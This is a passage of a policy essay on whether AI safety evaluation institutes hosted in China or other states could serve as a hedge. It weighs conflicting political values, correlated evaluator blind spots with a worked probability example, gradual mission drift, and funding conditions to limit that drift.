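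China's regulator and CAISI want opposite results on political content. The regulator would probably count a refusal to help organise a petition as a success, whereas CAISI would count it as censorship. They could both accept the figure of 86.1 per cent, but calling a lower figure safer would require taking a view on whether citizens should be free to organise.

The political work may also be impossible to separate from the rest. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 per cent. An evaluator who was not allowed to mention Tibet would miss that fault, even though the fault is purely technical.

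### Variety as protection

Differing values might also be an advantage, because evaluators who share a culture tend to overlook the same things, and evaluators from elsewhere may notice them. Sacks notes that Chinese courts have ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Most Western safety institutes do not treat job losses as their concern.

Suppose two Western teams each miss 20 per cent of serious faults, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6. Together they miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6 per cent. If the first team instead worked with a host team that missed 40 per cent, but whose misses were unrelated to its own, together they would miss 8 per cent, so the host team would be the better partner despite being less skilled.

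This argument supports having both teams, but it is a poor argument for the hedge because the benefit exists only while both are working. If the Western team closes, the host team alone would miss 40 per cent of the dangers, twice as many as the second Western team would. The calculation also assumes that both teams look for the same dangers and report what they find. An institute that spends its time checking answers about Taiwan does not help find biological risks.

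### How a hedge could drift

A second site could begin with the right aims and gradually change them. Because "safety" is a broad word, each step might look reasonable. The institute might start by studying cyber-attacks, add deepfakes because a ministry is worried about fraud, then add deepfakes of ministers, and finally test whether chatbots spread rumours about the government. Western funders might not notice, because they would not need the site's results while their own institutes were working well.

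If 10 per cent of the remaining work on catastrophic dangers moved to other subjects each year, 59 per cent would be left after five years. If usability fell in proportion, the host site would then be no better than the second Western site in the worked example. The 10 per cent is a guess, but slow drift of this kind can ruin a hedge even if the host makes no dramatic decision.

Drift could also come from the models an institute uses as tools. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, says that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Communist Party's guidance from them. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a version of its South-East Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. If Singapore's safety institute used such a model to grade other models' answers, some of Beijing's values could affect the results without anyone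 there intending it.

Western institutes have also drifted in what they mean by safety. The British institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work in 2025, and the DeepSeek report from CAISI, the American institute, compared prices and market share as well as security. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the government's standard of ideological neutrality. Drift is therefore a problem with democratic hosts as well as autocratic ones, and a hedge could survive some of it if the two sites drifted in different directions and at different times. However, journalists and legislators noticed the Western changes within days and could criticize them openly, a freedom their counterparts in Abu Dhabi or Beijing lack.

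Funders could slow an institute's shift away from catastrophic dangers by specifying in its founding agreement which dangers it must work on, and by requiring it to publish how much staff time it spends on each. They could stop paying if the share spent on catastrophic dangers fell below, say, 60 per cent. That threat could influence a foreign branch such as FAR.AI's office in Singapore, but it would have very little effect on an institute that the host government funds.
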